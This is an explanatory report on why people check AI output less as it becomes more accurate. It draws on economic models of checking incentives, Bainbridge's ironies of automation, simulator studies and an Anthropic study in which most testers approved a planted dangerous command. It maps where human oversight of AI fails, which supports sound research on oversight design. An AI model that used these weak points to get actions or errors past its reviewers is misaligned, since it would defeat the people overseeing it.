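# Why people check AI less as it becomes more accurate, and what the remaining errors cost

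## The claim and the terms it needs

People check much automated work before it takes effect. Doctors sign notes that software has drafted, bank staff review loan files that an AI agent has put together, and pilots monitor the autopilot. When a system is usually right, reviewers tend to check it less, so the errors it still makes are more likely to get through. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before today's AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but such oversight can easily fail, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

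Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes, so they are not simply agreeable. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so approval is usually the right answer. To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

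These numbers are rough. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and those who reached fifty requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. The study measured how often people catch a rare error but did not vary the agent's accuracy, so it cannot show by itself that people would have caught a larger share of a worse agent's errors.

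### Errors before and after the check

The *checker* is the person whose job is to review a system's output before it takes effect, and *checking effort* is the time, attention or number of steps that the checker spends looking for errors in it. The *raw error rate*, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. Accuracy is one minus e. (Research on automation speaks of *reliability*, meaning how often the automated system performs its task correctly.) The *catch rate*, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker finds, and an *escaped error* is a wrong output that passes the check. It follows that

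escaped-error rate = e × (1 − d).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses the same identity with different letters. It defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation.

In medical dictation, for example, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% (the raw error rate) to 7.8% (the escaped-error rate), according to *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical documentation. The catch rate was therefore about 88%.

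The value of e depends on the standard used to count errors. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in the output of three AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations), found that the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An old system and a new one can therefore be compared only if both are reviewed under the same standard.

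More checking effort also doesn't always raise the catch rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident, but they missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the faults. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

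The catch rate depends on how easy the errors are to detect, so it can fall even when the checker does nothing differently. Suppose a system makes ten errors per hundred outputs, and the checker finds the eight glaring ones but misses the two subtle ones. The catch rate is 80%. If the developers then fix the eight glaring errors, the catch rate drops to zero, although the checker works just as hard and misses the same two errors as before.

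### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The worry about accurate systems usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three separate claims:

1. The catch rate falls as accuracy rises.
2. Escaped errors become more numerous.
3. Total cost rises, counting the checker's time, the repair of errors found and the harm from errors missed.

People easily confuse reduced checking, the cost of a single error and the total cost of errors. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if a reviewer never finds anything wrong, "your brain will tune out", and adds that a one-in-10,000 error may be very expensive for the bank. Even if both are true, the bank could lose less than it would with a system that was wrong one time in ten.

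*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model with high benchmark scores is more dangerous when it omits something, because its users trust it more. This claim applies only to cases where an omission has occurred. A lower catch rate does make a given error more likely to escape, but the number of errors that escape also depends on how often errors occur. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-loss fields, starts from the finding that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets and infers that verifying highly accurate output can cost more. That inference holds only if someone insists on roughly the old catch rate and pays for the effort to reach it. An organisation that cares only about its escaped-error rate could accept a lower catch rate with a system that makes fewer errors.

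The escaped-error rate can fall even when the catch rate falls too. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and a checker catches 80% of its errors, the escaped-error rate is 2%. If an upgrade then lowers the raw error rate to 2% and the checker relaxes, so that the catch rate drops to 30%, the escaped-error rate falls to 1.4%.

If the raw error rate starts at 5% instead, and the same checker catches 80% of errors, then 1% of outputs are uncaught errors. When the upgrade again lowers the raw error rate to 2% and the catch rate again falls to 30%, that share rises to 1.4%.

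In both examples, the share of errors that the checker misses rises from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5. Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 2% divides the errors by 5, so fewer get past the checker than before. Cutting it from 5% to 2% divides them by only 2.5, so more get past. For that smaller improvement to break even, the catch rate could fall only to 50%.

The escaped-error rate can't exceed the raw error rate, e, and equals it when nobody checks at all. So once the raw error rate falls below the old escaped-error rate, fewer errors escape than before, however little people check. In the improvement from 10% to 2%, the new raw error rate equals the old escaped-error rate, so even with no checking the escaped-error rate would have stayed at 2%. For the dictated notes, the old escaped-error rate was 7.8%. Software with a raw error rate below that, on the same kind of note and by the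 same standard, would let fewer errors through than the old software and its reviewers together, even if nobody read the drafts.

It also follows that accuracy gains put more at risk when people check well. A checker who catches 80% of errors misses 20%, so they become five times as likely to miss one if they stop checking. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6%, so cutting the rate of dangerous commands by about 14% would make up for it if they stopped checking entirely.

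The bound applies to rates. If a better system attracts more work, the number of escaped errors can grow while their share shrinks. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, applications to a review agency triple, better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

The opposite mistake is to treat the catch rate as fixed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the failure rates of a human who is 80% accurate and an AI that is 60% accurate to get a joint failure rate of 8%. This assumes that the two fail independently. For an AI that is 90% accurate, the same method gives 2%, but that figure holds only if the human still catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the human catches 50%, the joint failure rate is 5%, and if the human catches 20%, it is back to 8%.

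Calculating total cost requires putting a value on checking time and on errors, and the total can fall while the escaped-error rate rises, or rise while the rate falls. Lijo proposes reporting the value at which the decision would change. In Lijo's example, a tool cuts 18 minutes from each task but adds three escaped defects in every hundred, so it is worth using only if dealing with a defect later takes less than 600 minutes. The same calculation applies to the improvement from 5% to 2%, where escapes rose by four per thousand outputs. If lighter checking saves one minute per output, and repair time is left out, the change is worthwhile as long as an escaped error does less harm than losing 250 minutes. In the improvement from 10% to 2%, escapes fell from twenty per thousand to fourteen, but the total harm from them still grows if the remaining errors are on average more than about 1.4 times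 as harmful as the old ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known statement of the problem, though it gives no error rates. It is mostly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This report is concerned with two of those tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

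Taking over is hard because operators no longer get practice. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may now be an inexperienced operator, and may set the process oscillating when trying to steady it. Operators are also slower to recall knowledge of the plant that they seldom need. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act quickly on very little information. The emergency is also likely to call for unusual actions, which take more skill than routine work. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

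Monitoring also fails because attention lapses. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 experiments, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, and operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes the decisions because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a system "an impossible task". The paper's "final irony" is that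 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

In the terms above, Bainbridge argues that the catch rate falls after a system has run well for a long time, and that the person who does catch a failure may handle it badly. She does not claim that automated plants have more failures in total.

An episode at Wimbledon in 2025, the first year the tournament used automated line-calling, illustrates the two tasks. According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, someone had mistakenly switched the system off on part of one side of Centre Court, and it missed three calls in one game. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, did not know it was off but called two of the balls himself. On the third, with the game at stake, a player stopped play, and Helwerth telephoned to ask about the system, then ordered a replay. Under the rules,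 the call was his to make, and the player said afterwards that Helwerth admitted having seen the ball land out. By that account, he saw the ball correctly but failed to take over from the system.

Thirty years after Bainbridge, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, applies the argument to mathematics done by AI, with the qualification that some checks are bounded and take little effort. For example, a student who could not have solved an equation can still substitute the answer back into it. Deciding whether a step in a proof is valid, or whether a model suits the problem, takes nearly as much competence as doing the work, so lost practice weakens those checks most.

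### Different reasons for missing an error

Several terms for human failure in monitoring overlap in ordinary use, though they pick out different causes.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection of rare signals as a monitoring task continues. It can occur even when there is no machine to trust. In a typical laboratory task, 2% to 5% of events are signals that the observer should report (Grier, 2003). The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency of searchers to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It depends on how often targets appear, and even a searcher who has just started can show it.

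*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, and missing failures as a result. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes it from the vigilance decrement and links it to operators' experience of highly reliable systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

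*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, finds broad agreement that complacency involves monitoring below an optimal or normative rate. Applying this definition requires working out what that rate is. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does so for one flight simulation by calculating how often an ideal operator would look at each task. Without some such calculation, a missed failure is weak evidence of complacency, because an operator who looks as often as they should will still miss some. The term also implies that the operator is to blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the word's use in accident investigations, quotes the researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who object that so-called complacent behaviour may be the fault of poor system design.

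*Automation bias* is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This standard definition, by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions. The term covers errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning.

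Finally, a checker may decide to check less after weighing the time saved against the risk of an error. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance also discusses, describes reduced monitoring this way. The decision may or may not be a good one.

From the outside, these causes can look alike. A tester who approves the dangerous command after fifty harmless ones may be tired, may be paying less attention to the screen than the job requires, or may have reasonably concluded from the earlier commands that the next one will be harmless. A rest might help a tired tester, but it would not help one who has decided that reading the commands isn't worth the time. A larger penalty for mistakes might change that decision.

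## Why a checker has less reason to check a better system: formal models

Several economists and operations researchers have modelled checking as a decision in which the checker weighs the effort or expense of checking against the chance of finding an error. In most of these models, the checker is alert and knows exactly how often the system is wrong, yet checks a better system less.

### A rule for when to check

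Suppose a check costs c, and an escaped error costs the checker L. The check prevents that loss only if the output is wrong (probability e) and the checker finds the error (probability d). So it is worth making only if

e × d × L > c.

If a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $100, checking costs more than it saves when the system's error rate before checking is below 2.5%. At an error rate of 10%, each check prevents an average of $8 in losses. At 1%, it prevents an average of 80 cents, for a net loss of $1.20.

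Someone who follows this rule stops checking all at once. When the raw error rate is 3%, the checker looks at every output, and errors escape in 0.6% of them. If an upgrade lowers the raw error rate to 2%, the checker stops looking, and all of those errors escape. More than three times as many errors now get through, but the checker is better off because the combined cost of checking time and losses has fallen from $2.60 to $2 per output.

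That jump comes from treating the check as all or nothing, whereas most checkers can choose to read for one minute or ten. Suppose each minute costs $1 and finds about 39% of the remaining errors, and each missed error costs $100. At a raw error rate of 10%, the checker should read for about 3.2 minutes and catch 80% of errors. At 5%, the checker should read for about 1.8 minutes and catch 60%, and at 2%, checking isn't worth starting. The escaped-error rate is 2% in all three cases, because the reduction in checking exactly cancels the gain in accuracy. If the remaining errors get harder to find with each minute, better accuracy does reduce escapes. If a reviewer has to read most of a loan file before any discrepancy can show up, escapes can rise as accuracy improves, as they do with the all-or-nothing check.

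The rule also treats the catch rate, d, as fixed. If an upgrade removes the easy errors and checkers catch only 40% of the rest, checking stops being worthwhile when the raw error rate falls to 5%, instead of 2.5%.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the system's output comes with a degree of confidence, and the checker decides case by case. A recruiter must accept or reject job applicants, of whom a share p are good. A machine gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Good applicants' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), and the others' follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the machine's precision. When a = 1, both groups' scores have the same distribution, so the score is useless. As a grows, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and the others' near 0.

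The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into a probability P that the applicant is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

A more precise machine pushes P closer to 1 for any score above one half, and closer to 0 for any score below it. The recruiter can decide on P alone or make an effort, which always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by C. A right decision is worth 1, so effort yields 1 − C, while deciding on P alone yields the larger of P and 1 − P. The recruiter therefore makes an effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

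Dell'Acqua concludes that the combined accuracy of recruiter and machine is U-shaped in the machine's precision. The recruiter is always right at both extremes, after examining everyone when the machine is useless and nobody when it is perfect. In between, some scores are convincing enough that the recruiter skips the examination, and a few of those scores are misleading.

The depth of the U depends heavily on the assumption that effort always works. The table assumes half the applicants are good. In the third column, effort costs 0.2 and always gives the right answer. In the fourth, it costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, so the recruiter examines the same applicants as in the third.

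| Machine's accuracy alone | Applicants the recruiter examines | Joint error rate, effort always right | Joint error rate, effort right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

If a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, the joint error rate peaks at about 4.4%, when the machine alone is right about 80% of the time. The recruiter ignores a useless machine and makes no mistakes, so no imperfect machine can match that result. If effort makes the recruiter right only 90% of the time, the joint error rate starts at 10%, rises to about 10.5%, and returns to 10% by the time the machine alone is 75% accurate. Every improvement after that lowers it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect effort is a simplification, and says that without it the curve would be J-shaped and the "core tension"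 would remain. That is correct, but in this example the rise in errors shrinks from about 4.4 percentage points to about 0.5.

The left end of the U also requires p to lie between C and 1 − C. If only one applicant in twenty is good and C is 0.2, a recruiter with a useless machine does better by rejecting everyone than by examining them.

A second theorem holds that recruiters who underrate the machine make better decisions with it, because their distrust leads them to examine more applicants. This result also depends on the assumption of perfect effort. In practice, a distrustful recruiter might overrule a machine that was right.

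The model measures performance by accuracy alone, and so leaves out what the recruiter gains by working less. In the 75% row, perfect effort costs the recruiter 0.12 per applicant instead of 0.2, which more than makes up for the 4% of wrong decisions. The loss falls on an employer who wants accuracy and doesn't care how hard the recruiter works. (Dell'Acqua also ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters to test the prediction.)

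Not checking the cases where the AI is confident may be good policy anyway. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people do put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their analysis lets the AI decide those cases alone and sends the uncertain ones to people.

### Paying someone else to check

Employers usually hire other people to check AI output, and often cannot see how carefully those people check. Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that this makes a reliable AI expensive to supervise, a problem they called the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out the argument and generalises it.

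Suppose the employer pays a bonus b for each output that proves correct. A worker who passes on whatever the AI produces earns it with probability 1 − e. A worker who checks, and corrects any error found, earns it with probability 1 − e + e × d. Checking thus adds b × e × d to expected pay, so a worker who cares only about money will check if

b ≥ c / (e × d).

If a check costs the worker $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors, the bonus has to be at least $12.50 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $125 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Nearly all of that money is paid for outputs that were already right and would have earned the bonus without a check.

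The employer may then refuse to pay for checks that are worth making. At a raw error rate of 10%, a check is worth its $1 cost if an escaped error does more than $12.50 of damage, but paying the bonus is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds about $153. At 1%, the two thresholds are $125 and about $15,600. If the damage falls between the two thresholds, nobody makes the check, even though it would save more than it costs the worker.

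An employer in this position has several rational options, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal. It may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it. Relying on the AI entirely can be sensible. If the error rate is 1% and each error does $100 of damage, errors cost $1 per output on average, so a $1 check would save nothing even if it caught every error.

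Knowledge at Wharton also reports that employers do better with an AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but all its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the work. Within that tenth it is wrong 10% of the time, so a $12.50 bonus is enough, and the other nine tenths need no checking. For every hundred outputs, the most the employer can pay in bonuses drops from $12,500 to $125. The worker has to know where the AI is weak. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls this a "third skill", beyond reviewing and fixing AI output. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to the AI and step in on the others.

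The bonus is this expensive partly because the model assumes that the employer cannot observe effort and that pay cannot be negative. If the employer could observe effort, it could pay $1 per check directly. In a lot of reviewing, it can't. An employer can log that someone opened a file, but the overseers of a coding agent mentioned earlier worked visibly and still missed the faults because they ran the wrong checks. If pay could be negative, a $125 fine for each wrong output would motivate the worker as much as a $125 bonus for each right one, and a diligent worker would pay it on only one output in 500. But few people would take a job with such fines, and Yin and colleagues rule them out.

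The third assumption is that the employer pays output by output. Suppose it instead pays one bonus for each batch of 100 outputs with no errors. At a raw error rate of 1%, about $221 per batch is enough to make it worth checking all 100, and expected pay comes to about $1.81 per output instead of $125. The worker bears more risk, because even someone who checks everything will lose the bonus on 18% of batches. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a given number of outputs, no rule based only on which outputs prove correct can escape the problem entirely. As the raw error rate approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit. For simple per-output bonuses it grows at least in proportion to 1/e. For rules in general, the minimum they derive rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/e for workers indifferent to risk. (They propose planting deliberate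 errors and paying workers who catch them.)

The contracting model leaves out every motive except pay. Knowledge at Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but the model can't establish it because its workers have no professional norms. A doctor may read a note before signing it because an error could harm a patient or end the doctor's career. Either motive works like a larger L in the checking rule, making checking worthwhile at lower error rates.

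### Who has the final say

An employer can also motivate people by letting them make the decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a firm that must choose among projects of unknown value. A human employee is more likely to find out which projects are good if they put in more effort. An AI finds out with probability A, at no extra cost. The employee's favourite project is worth α times as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite, where α is between 0 and 1. The AI always recommends the firm's favourite, which the employee likes less.

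If the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. The employee's reward for effort is proportional to the probability of that, 1 − A, so a better AI leads to less effort. If the employee has authority, effort is useful even when the AI has an answer, because the employee can replace the AI's choice with one they prefer. Employees therefore try harder when they have the final say, which can be a reason for a firm to leave them in charge even if the AI would decide better.

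Athey and colleagues work through a case in which the cost of effort rises with its square. When the AI has authority, the firm's payoff, as a share of the best project's value, is

A + (1 − A)² × α.

With α = 0.8 and no AI, the firm's payoff is 0.8. As A, the probability that the AI finds the best project, rises from zero, the payoff falls to about 0.69 at A = 0.375 and returns to 0.8 only at A = 0.75. A firm that can only get an AI less accurate than that would do better without one.

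In that example, an employee working without the AI puts in enough effort to succeed every time. Dell'Acqua makes the same assumption, and both results depend on it. Athey and colleagues prove that a better AI always benefits the firm if employees' effort doesn't respond too strongly to the improvement. With this cost function, that condition holds whenever the employee alone would succeed no more than half the time. A better AI also always benefits the firm if employees' preferences differ enough from the firm's, because their effort is then worth little to the firm.

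The model yields four kinds of AI. A *replacement* AI is good enough to be given authority, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible. An *augmentation* AI advises people, who keep authority and don't work much less as the AI improves. An *unreliable* AI has authority, but the firm makes it less accurate than it could so that people keep working. An *antagonistic* AI advises people who have authority, but it recommends things they dislike, so they work to find something better to propose.

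Athey gives a hiring example in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). Managers who prefer applicants like themselves might read every application if an unbiased AI kept recommending other people. They would do this to make a case for the applicants they preferred, so the extra effort would not help a firm that wanted to remove the bias.

The model has a large gap as an account of checking. When the basic version of the AI fails, it makes no recommendation, so everyone knows it has failed. The employee fills in when the AI has no answer, and never has to notice that a confident answer is wrong. An extension lets the AI recommend inferior projects, but the employee still searches independently instead of inspecting the AI's choice.

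### Similar workers, different behaviour

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. Workers differ in how fast they do the task and how good they are at finding AI errors. Each worker chooses what share of tasks to hand over and how much effort to put into checking.

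For a given amount of checking, each task handed over changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. The worker therefore hands over every task if that amount is positive and none if it is negative. As a result, two workers with almost the same ability can behave completely differently, with one handing over everything and the other nothing. The worker decides whether to check at all by the rule at the start of this section, but with a smaller L, because redoing a faulty task takes work and the worker may get it wrong again.

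The firm can lose when a worker starts handing the task to the AI, because it has more at stake than the worker does. In Huang and colleagues' example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the firm, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who cannot spot AI errors at all and whose effort cost is 1.25 does the task by hand, because handing it over would lower the chance of success by ten points and the worker's expected gain from success by 1.4. If the AI improves to 67%, that loss shrinks to 1.12, so the worker hands over everything and the success rate falls from 75% to 67%.

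Better checking skill can have a similar but much smaller effect. With the same stakes and the original AI, a worker for whom the task costs 1 does it by hand if their checking skill is below a certain level. A worker just above that level hands every task to the AI, catches about a third of its errors, and has a success rate of 74.1% instead of 75%.

The switch is sharp because the model assumes that every delegated task is worth the same. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the share of work a person delegates, some workers delegate only part of it and the switch becomes gradual. The firm still loses, because its loss depends on the difference between its stakes and the worker's. If their stakes were the same, a worker who chose to delegate would leave the firm better off too. In both examples the AI is also worse than the worker. Once it is more accurate than the worker,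 delegating the task raises the success rate even if nobody checks.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data on chest X-ray readings. One clinician got 44.7% of 38 cases entirely right alone and 39.5% with the AI, but took about a third less time with it. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The gap is two cases, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence for the theory. The model also treats each task separately, so it leaves out how people might learn from experience with the AI or gradually lose the habit of checking.

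### When adequate work becomes easy

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, get a similar result without making the AI's output any more accurate. Their worker chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which produces one with probability q. The firm sees only the result, and cannot pay less than zero. To get high effort, it has to pay for a good result at least

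(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q).

This formula generalizes Bastani and Cachon's. The numerator is the extra effort that careful work takes, and the denominator is how much that effort improves the chance of success. In Bastani and Cachon's model, AI shrinks the denominator. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both careful and low-effort work easier, but low-effort work more so, which enlarges the numerator. They base this on studies of writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most.

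Suppose a good result is worth $100 to the firm, and that high effort always produces one while low effort does so 80% of the time. High effort costs the worker $10 and low effort $6. The firm must pay $20 to get high effort, which leaves it $80. Low effort would take an average payment of $6 and leave it $74, so the firm pays for high effort. AI then cuts the cost of high effort to $9 and of low effort to $3. High effort now requires a payment of $30 and would leave the firm $70, so it switches to low effort, which leaves it $77. Although both levels of effort now cost less, the firm's profit has fallen from $80 to $77, the worker's gain over staying at home has fallen from $10 to nothing, and one result in five is bad.

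A firm in this position would rather do without the AI, but it may have no choice. Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so even when it leaves both them and the firm worse off.

The result reverses if AI saves more effort on careful work than on adequate work. For example, a tool that finds the source behind each figure in a report might save little time for someone who never checks figures and a great deal for someone who always does. Paying people to work carefully would then become cheaper. Fahn and colleagues hold the quality of low-effort work fixed to isolate the effect on incentives. They note that letting AI improve low-effort work would weaken incentives in much the same way, but would also raise output directly. Any assessment of a real AI system would have to count that gain.

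### Mistaken beliefs and fading skill

In all these models, joint performance can fall because the person who decides how hard to check doesn't bear the full loss from an error, or counts the effort saved as a benefit that the performance measure leaves out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines a different cause. In its model, a worker divides limited time among projects to get as much successful work done as possible. When the AI improves, the worker spends less effort on each project and takes on more of them. If the worker judges the AI correctly, total output always rises.

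A worker who overrates the AI may put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI then lowers total output. A worker who underrates it still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. If a company's reviewers already share its goals, giving them an accurate error rate for the AI is therefore more useful than offering a larger bonus. Qi and Wang's result depends on the worker having other projects and spending the saved time on them.

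These models also take the checker's skill as given, although Bainbridge argued that skill fades when operators no longer practise. *The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a model of that process, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. People gain skill when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on a share of cases equal to

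γ / (φ × e + γ),

where φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. If the two rates are equal, the share is 91% when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 99% when it is wrong 1% of the time. A better AI gives people fewer errors to learn from, so they need more practice to make up for it.

The result holds only if people learn more from the AI's errors than from its correct answers. If they learned just as much from confirming a correct answer, the necessary share would not depend on the AI's accuracy. With equal rates of learning and forgetting, it would be one half. Learning as much from correct answers as from errors seems more plausible for a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer than for one who looks at the answer first.

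## Simulator experiments on monitoring automation

Most of the models above assume a checker who knows how often the system fails and decides how closely to check. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how people behave in practice. They seat someone at a simulated cockpit or radar screen, automate part of the work, make the automation fail occasionally, and count the failures the person catches.

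In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, participants had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick and manually pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored four engine gauges and corrected most of the faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

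*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this version in detail, as run with 24 participants. Sixteen engine faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the automation caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer on one gauge settled away from its centre, and the participant had ten seconds to press a key before the fault cleared by itself. For a quarter of the participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 in every block, a reliability of 87.5%. For another quarter, it caught nine (56.25%). For the other half, its reliability switched between those two levels every block.

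Participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. The two groups detected failures at roughly the same rate at first, then diverged. Across all participants, the automation failed equally often in both conditions (4.5 times per block on average), so a difference in the number of failures can't explain the gap. Parasuraman and colleagues favoured an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way.

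The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final session. The constant-reliability group improved but did not reach the other group's level.

When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

The large effect in this study came from constant versus varying reliability, so it does not prove that people monitor a more reliable system less well. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between participants with a constant 87.5% reliability and those with a constant 56.25%, which they called somewhat surprising. There were only six people at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Taken at face value, though, the result means that fewer faults went undetected with the more reliable system. If both groups caught a third of the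 computer's failures, about 8% of all engine faults got past both computer and person at 87.5% reliability, compared with about 29% at 56.25%.

### Experiments that varied the level of reliability

Later work did find the effect that people attribute to the 1993 study. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that detection got worse as reliability rose. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) recorded where people looked as well as which failures they detected. Their work that year also found an effect of reliability level.

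Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested systems with reliability closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, participants flew by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reported the same two studies and also found that individuals who reported more trust in automation were worse monitors overall. The mental difficulty of the monitoring task was among the strongest influences on performance.

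These studies support the claim that the catch rate falls as accuracy rises. Whether more failures escape is a separate matter, and Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, provide unusually good figures for it. They gave 65 engineering students much the same flight simulation, with 13 students in each of five groups. One group had no help with the gauges. The others had an alarm that lit up for some share of the faults, though the student still had to find the affected gauge and reset it. Over 30 minutes each group faced 624 faults in total, and the percentages that Onnasch and colleagues report convert into these counts:

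| Alarm reliability | Faults the alarm missed | Of these, faults the students caught | Faults missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 146 (75%) | 49 |
| 75% | 156 | 110 (71%) | 46 |
| 87.5% | 78 | 45 (58%) | 33 |
| 93.75% | 39 | 20 (51%) | 19 |

The students' catch rate was about a third lower with the best alarm than with the worst, but fewer than half as many faults escaped both alarm and student. The difference in catch rate was not statistically significant, and the 51% is a rough figure because each student with the best alarm had only three missed faults to find in half an hour. The last column leaves out faults that the alarm signalled but the student failed to reset. When Onnasch and colleagues counted every fault, detection by student and alarm together was best with the most reliable alarm, although the four alarm groups no longer differed significantly by the last ten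 minutes.

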